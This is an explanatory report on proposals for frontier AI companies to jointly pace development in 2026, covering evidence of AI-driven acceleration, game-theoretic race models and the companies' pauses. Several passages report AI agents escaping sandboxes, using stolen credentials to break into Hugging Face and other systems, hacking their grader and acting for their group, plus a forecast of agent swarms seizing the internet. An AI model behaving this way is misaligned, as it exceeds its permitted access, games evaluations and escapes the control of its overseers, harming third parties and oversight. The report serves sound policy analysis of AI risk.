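# Coordinated preparation by AI companies for rapid advances in AI capability

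## What does it mean for AI companies to prepare together, and why is it proposed now?

Coordinated preparation means that rival frontier developers get ready together for rapid advances in what AI can do, instead of each deciding alone how fast to go and how much care to take. Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026, the best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. They sell competing products, and each wants to have the best model first.

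A growing part of those advances comes from AI itself. Building a new model takes a lot of programming and many experiments, and existing models now do much of both. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs. It is "full" when the cycle needs no human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company's in-house institute, says that full recursive self-improvement has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Today's models occasionally pursue things their developers did not intend, which is known as misalignment. The main worry about full recursive self-improvement, also described in the essay, is that if such models build the next generation, and that generation builds another, these rare faults could become more common while humans understand them less.

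Pausing and pacing are different proposals for dealing with rapid advances in AI capability. A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models, while pacing deliberately limits how fast capabilities advance as development continues. A company or person can favour pacing and oppose a pause, as several people discussed in this report do.

Joint preparation covers more than either. Roughly in order of how much each company gives up, rivals could:

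- share information about accidents, dangerous capabilities and the speed of their own progress;
- adopt common standards for testing, securing and monitoring models, which several companies promised to work on in the White House Accord of September 2026;
- admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with continuing, employee-like access who check a developer's safety practices;
- build the means to slow down later, such as agreed triggers and ways of checking that everyone complies;
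- agree on a limit to the pace of progress, or on a joint pause.

Only the last of these is meant to slow development. People often conflate them in public debate, so someone who wants companies to share incident reports can end up defending a moratorium.

### The evidence that progress has sped up

The case for acting now depends heavily on how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic has published the most about its own operations. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's stock-market filing, puts Claude's share above 90% for September and the volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at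 more than 45 times the 2024 level.

These figures are counts of code, and Anthropic called even the eightfold one "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and indicate little about quality. The jump from eight to 45 within one quarter is stronger evidence that the counts overstate productivity, since it is hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as useful between spring and summer. Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the best internal model as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

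Research also involves work beyond coding, such as choosing experiments and deciding which results to trust. Anthropic built an index to cover this broader work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 17 September that, by this index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, described the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" refers to the level just below full autonomy, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a human supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at that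 level, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached level 5.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work progresses. Claude also grades its own contribution. The figure counts work above a threshold, so a modest improvement in the model can push many tasks past it at once, and the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate the underlying change.

Two of Anthropic's narrower tests help to show what human researchers still contribute. The first asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The second test, of judgement, used 129 moments when one of Anthropic's researchers had gone down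 an unproductive path. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude decided whether the model's proposal or the human's was better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, the models won only about 20% of the time on 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step was already strong.

In November, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an outside estimate of the overall effect. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing resources and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of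 the speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. It is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

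Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it may sound next to a 45-fold rise in code. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. The argument assumes, as a simplification, that a model's capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To reach four while computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so research must yield improvements three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times for this speedup.

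Researchers, though, need computing power for experiments as well as time to think. If labour and experiments matter equally, and output varies with the square root of each, then making two to three times the discoveries with the same experimental hardware requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised this to perhaps tenfold, because the easy ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold. The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square-root assumption, and Cotra called it very uncertain. Still, the argument explains how a company could speed up its researchers enormously and see its models improve only twice as fast. It also explains the alarm, since progress would accelerate beyond that doubling if better models sped up the researchers further.

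Whether AI assistance caused the doubling is a separate dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared several possible trend curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through a problem before answering. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) applied this explanation to METR's finding soon after it appeared, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024 and still growing. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were still too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show a single break of similar size in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost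 a year later. This is a serious rival explanation, but outsiders cannot tell which is right because METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted passages.

OpenAI's figures are of another kind. Before a model learns to answer questions or write programs to order, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For a test text of N pieces, the loss is

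L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity, the other common name for the measure, is the exponential of L. In November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of this quantity and proposed it as a yardstick for the whole industry. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood.

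METR's staff then fitted two straight lines to the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) reported that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity shrank by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. The data cover 13 models, and the loss was measured on OpenAI's own code.

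Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, which can be most of what users notice, so the ratio of seven does not mean that AI is improving seven times faster. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Much of the ratio therefore comes from how slow progress was in the earlier period on this measure. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which may distort the comparison with the oldest models, and that the test set is small.

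The earlier slowness may even fully explain the kink in the graph. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then caught up by applying a backlog of ordinary human research. gw didn't insist that this was true, but offered it as the default hypothesis against which to judge others. A comparison with other developers would help. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with a loss curve for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea of shared measures but warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

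The claim that AI progress has sped up is fairly well supported. It is plausible that work done by AI is the main cause, and the people who have seen the most evidence lean towards this view, but they cannot show their reasons. The claim that the speed-up will cause further speed-ups is a forecast.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The idea of slowing down predates these measurements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI the same year. No company stopped training in response to the letter.

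On 4 June 2026, according to Scientific American, the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. Besides the figures on code, the essay describes three scenarios: the trend might stall, AI might do most of the development work while humans still choose the direction, or AI systems might design their successors by themselves. It considers the second the likely course. *When AI builds itself* says that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, and that Anthropic would expect to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who was in the lead.

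On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had got out of a closed test environment and onto the open internet. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the cybersecurity test they were sitting. A second company, Modal Labs, was also a victim, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident had led the company to pause its training, and that society might need time to strengthen its defences against each new level of capability.

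A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its premise was that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that the world has no tools for controlling the pace if they succeed. The signatories asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Nolan. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but did want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

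SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gave a total of 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Pachocki of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* recorded that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Such an endorsement is easy to give, because tools for slowing development have no effect until someone uses them.

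On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for a slowdown now: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

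The essay also explains why Amodei supports slowing in 2026 but thinks a pause was wrong in 2023, when nobody could have made good use of the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their misalignment would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and researchers can learn from it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The argument fails if researchers would achieve little in that time.

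By pacing, Amodei meant that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He was explicit that this does not require halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian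 ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals backed the essay the day it was published. An hour after publication, Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The four companies had not agreed on what oversight should involve or how much to slow down, and only Anthropic had committed itself to a specific step. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing development without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, people would know that they had been seeking regulation in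 their own favour or staging an election-season stunt.

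## Why might a company not slow down or prepare on its own?

The standard reply to Sacks's dare is that a company that slows down by itself loses ground, while someone else builds equally dangerous models. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that no single laboratory could ease off because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each party has a reason not to. Its severity depends mostly on how much a company can gain by racing while its rivals are careful.

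### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each developing a new model. Each can take care, which means spending the time needed to make the model safe, or race to release it. Neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers below are illustrative and represent everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and its own exposure to a disaster.

| | B takes care | B races |
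|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B takes care, company A gets 3 points by taking care and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by racing. A therefore gets one point more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both took care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is reckless or ignorant of the danger. Promising each other to take care would not help, since each would still gain a point by breaking its promise.

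A fine, a lawsuit, or customers who avoid careless companies might lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If B is careful, A then gets 3 by taking care and 2 by racing, so once both are careful, neither gains by switching. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and A's choice depends on how much it trusts B to take care. If A thinks B will take care with probability p, taking care is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Care is the better choice if p is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

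If companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to be careful as long as the others are, they can solve their problem by convincing each other that they will be careful. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by being less careful whatever the others do, unless something changes the payoffs or the companies expect to face the same choice again.

### When the companies meet again

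AI companies train one model after another, and each can respond to what its rival did last time. Go back to the payoff of 4 for the lone racer, and suppose that each company takes care until the other races, and from then on races for good. Let δ be the chance, after any round, that there will be another. Staying careful earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Racing earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good if

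δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

A company that stops cooperating gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round. When δ is one third, the average number of later rounds is one half, so the expected loss is 1 point, which equals the gain.

The chance of another round needs to be at least one third only if the rival notices the racing immediately. If the rival takes one round longer to notice, the racer collects 4 twice, and the chance has to be at least 58%. Slow detection makes racing more attractive, which is one reason agreements to slow down need verification.

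A race with a decisive winner is a bigger threat. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4, because the winner would dominate the industry. The required chance of another round rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or 78%, while the actual chance falls, because a decisive win ends the game. A company that reached full recursive self-improvement might pull so far ahead that its rivals could never retaliate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, even if no single system were a sudden leap.

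Askell and colleagues allowed that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead rather than a race with a finish line. Being first is often worth less than it seems, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. So far the race does look perpetual. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). If no company can keep a lead, a company that races alone gains little lasting advantage. But when the gap is narrow, a small shortcut can change who is in front, and Askell and colleagues expected close front-runners to find cooperation harder.

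### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, put the choice in a general form. A company does better by cooperating if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is its confidence that the other will cooperate, a is its payoff when both do, b its payoff when it cooperates alone, c its payoff when it alone defects, and d its payoff when both defect. Each of the five letters gives a way to make cooperation likelier:

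- high trust (a larger p), for example because companies can see how their rivals behave;
- shared upside (a larger a), such as customers who pay more for safe products;
- low exposure (a larger b), so that a careful company loses less if its rival races;
- low advantage (a smaller c), through fines or liability for whoever cuts corners;
- shared downside (a smaller d), when a careless industry would hurt all its members.

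By cooperation they meant that companies keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety. The companies can go on competing over everything else.

These factors affect one another. A company that shows it is careful gives its rival a reason to be careful too, which justifies more trust. Distrust can build in the same way. Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies: correcting mistaken beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, however, racing scores one point higher at every value of p. More trust alone would not change a company's best choice there, so companies would have to start with measures that alter the payoffs.

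Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for much of the harm they cause. The researchers expected all three to be weaker for AI. Customers and regulators both struggle to judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

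Real companies' choices are less clear-cut than cooperating or defecting. A company can invest a little more or less in safety, it can neglect a danger it failed to foresee, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word.

### A model of a race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at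 e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. Take the case in which the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because a rival's AI would be just as likely to work and only enmity makes the difference. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

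s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more when μ is large, because skill then counts for more than shortcuts.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

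| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, lower enmity between teams never increases the danger and usually reduces it. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

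Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, companies' ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them, and that knowing everyone's capability is often the most dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up, so it takes few precautions when the runner-up is close. This is worrying if leads of a few months are typical in AI, and it is a reason for some caution about publishing measures of progress, such as the pretraining loss OpenAI published. The finding is compatible with Askell and colleagues' advice to be open, because their point about trust concerns how a company intends to behave, while the danger here comes from knowing how close behind a rival is. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreement.

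These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with no intermediate stages, in which only the winner can cause a disaster and teams cannot make agreements about precautions. In 2026, by contrast, companies had accidents along the way and could learn from them. The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging teams into joint projects.

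OpenAI's Charter, its founding statement of principles, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. That would leave one fewer team in the race and remove much of the enmity. But OpenAI would first have to decide that the competitor fit the description. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) contrasted such public commitments with the companies' multi-billion-dollar valuations and their incentive to win market share, and concluded that there was a real risk of a race to the bottom, even if no one intended it.

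### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also raise standards, and calls this the "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. In the two-company game, this would raise the payoff for taking care and lower the payoff for racing alone, making a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

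The mechanism is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety. The evidence for its strength is mostly Amodei's experience, and the hiring story includes no example of a practice that spread this way. Researchers and customers can also reward only what they can see, which includes published safety methods but usually not a decision to delay training the next model by two months.

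Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this the main problem with the strategy, because Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can lead the race to the top, and its rivals join both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so if every company matched them, the world would still be unsafe and would reach superintelligence sooner. Amodei also says that the race to the top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in front, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to lead. A smaller worry is that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what matters in recruitment.

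It is hard to say whether Anthropic has raised standards more than it has sped up the race, because nobody can observe an AI industry without the company. More fundamentally, Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how much careful engineering can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, in which case spreading good practice is most of what is needed. If Mowshowitz is right about superintelligence, the time lost to a faster race matters more.

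### What the companies have done alone

Anthropic had committed to unilaterally pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Its reasoning followed the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic explained in its revised policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

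On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, as did many other jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new monitoring may cost OpenAI more than the pause, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models for as long as the rules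 apply.

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its own safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping". Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and in the same article Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, the competition for talent that Amodei describes helped slow OpenAI down, but it did not make a rival slow down too.

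The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Inference means running a finished or partly trained model. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September and, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, ended it on 1 October. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

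Anthropic took partly similar steps this time. 北京商报 reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, frozen some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. But the newspaper described these steps as a response to Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have matched either of OpenAI's pauses, even though the heads of Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed pacing two weeks before the second.

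Both pauses went further than the prisoner's dilemma would predict for a company whose rivals keep going, but they do not refute it. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and repairing its systems was in its own interest whatever anyone else did. It also kept its products on sale, and each general halt was short compared with the gap between leading companies. The pauses show that OpenAI would accept some disruption to protect itself, but they are weaker evidence that a company would do so mainly to protect other people.

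Anthropic's delay comes closer to that test. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Lotz reported that no security incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and in the same essay announced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses certain new models for research on their successors. The delay applied to one stage of one model's development, and securing the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Outsiders cannot easily tell when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Still, a company in a close race delayed its work by weeks without an emergency, which fits Amodei's view of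 the industry better than the pessimistic models. No rival had announced a matching delay by early December.

On the day of Amodei's disclosure, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They said that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and warned that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. They asked for shared rules requiring every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed capability thresholds.

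## Would slowing down together be safer than letting development run its course?

In asking for shared rules, Altman and Brockman assume that a slower pace would make AI safer. But extra time helps only if people use it to reduce the danger and developers who have not slowed down don't use it to get ahead.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei's main argument for slowing down is that it would give time for alignment research. A pause in 2023 would not have helped with that, because the models were too weak. In September Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, agents sacrificed themselves for the success of their group and tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Researchers could not have studied this behavior in a 2023 chatbot.

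This argument is good when applied to experiments but weaker when applied to institutions. Anthropic's June 2026 essay pointed out that countries took decades to build the inspection systems behind arms control treaties, and added, "We don't have that long" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Governments could have started training inspectors and drafting rules in 2023, even if the models at the time were uninteresting to study. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. If political institutions are that slow, three more years to prepare would have been useful.

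Companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another country can steal a model's weights or copy the methods behind it. The paper cites a 2024 study by the think tank RAND for the view that frontier developers are not on track to keep out a state's spies and would probably need help to do so.

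Some decisions also belong to the public. Amodei wants society to have a say in how people use AI, and thinks a slower pace would leave more time for the debate. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a question-and-answer piece from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht says that development is breaking away from government oversight and even from the companies' own safety measures. Singer worries about how companies and governments would use a slower period. That worry is fair, since Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

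Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not even be slower, just as a distance runner who holds back early can finish sooner. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Over the summer, its agents also took over a German software wiki as a message board and entered a non-public Australian Medicare portal, among other places. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity, and cleaning up after these incidents took time. But the evidence comes mostly from one company, and precautions take time too. Avoiding accidents might save enough time to offset a few weeks of extra care, but hardly the year or two that Amodei would like.

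### What people might lose by waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, a year's delay would mean that some people die of diseases that would otherwise have been cured in time. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The reduction in risk needed to justify such a delay depends on whose lives one counts. Suppose that AI would bring benefits at a steady rate for 100 years, and that a catastrophe at the start would eliminate them all. A year's delay loses one hundredth of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one percentage point. Someone who has ten years to live and counts only those years would lose a tenth of the benefits, and so should demand a reduction of about ten percentage points. A seriously ill patient and someone thinking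 mainly of later generations can therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about slowing down.

Pacing would delay only some of the benefits, though. In Parrack's version, companies cap the computing power they use for research and development but continue to deploy AI. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and would wait longer only for better ones. The harm from waiting is therefore real but smaller than "a year's delay" suggests, particularly where clinical trials or hospital budgets slow progress more than the limits of existing models do.

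Other critics think the danger is too speculative to justify major sacrifices. As Amodei concedes, nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and the economic damage was minimal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, summarise their assessment of the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much that would speed up gains in AI's capabilities or whether it would pose severe risks. They still favoured some preparation by governments, partly because the possible harm is so serious. That reasoning supports modest measures such as incident reporting better than it supports a slowdown, which would require major sacrifices and therefore more confidence that the danger is real.

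Amodei replies that the agents' motives in the Hugging Face incident matter more than the damage, because similar motives in more capable agents could be catastrophic. The forecast that such a swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months refers to the period between March and September 2027. If nothing like that happens by then, the sceptics will have a better case, though not a conclusive one, because companies have tightened their security since Amodei wrote.

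A slowdown could also make later progress more sudden. According to Goldstein, the total computing capacity of AI chips has more than quadrupled each year since 2022. Suppose that growth continued while all companies agreed to train with no more computing power than they use today. If the agreement collapsed after a year, they could immediately begin training runs four times as large. They would skip the intermediate models, in which researchers might have noticed a new fault while it was still mild.

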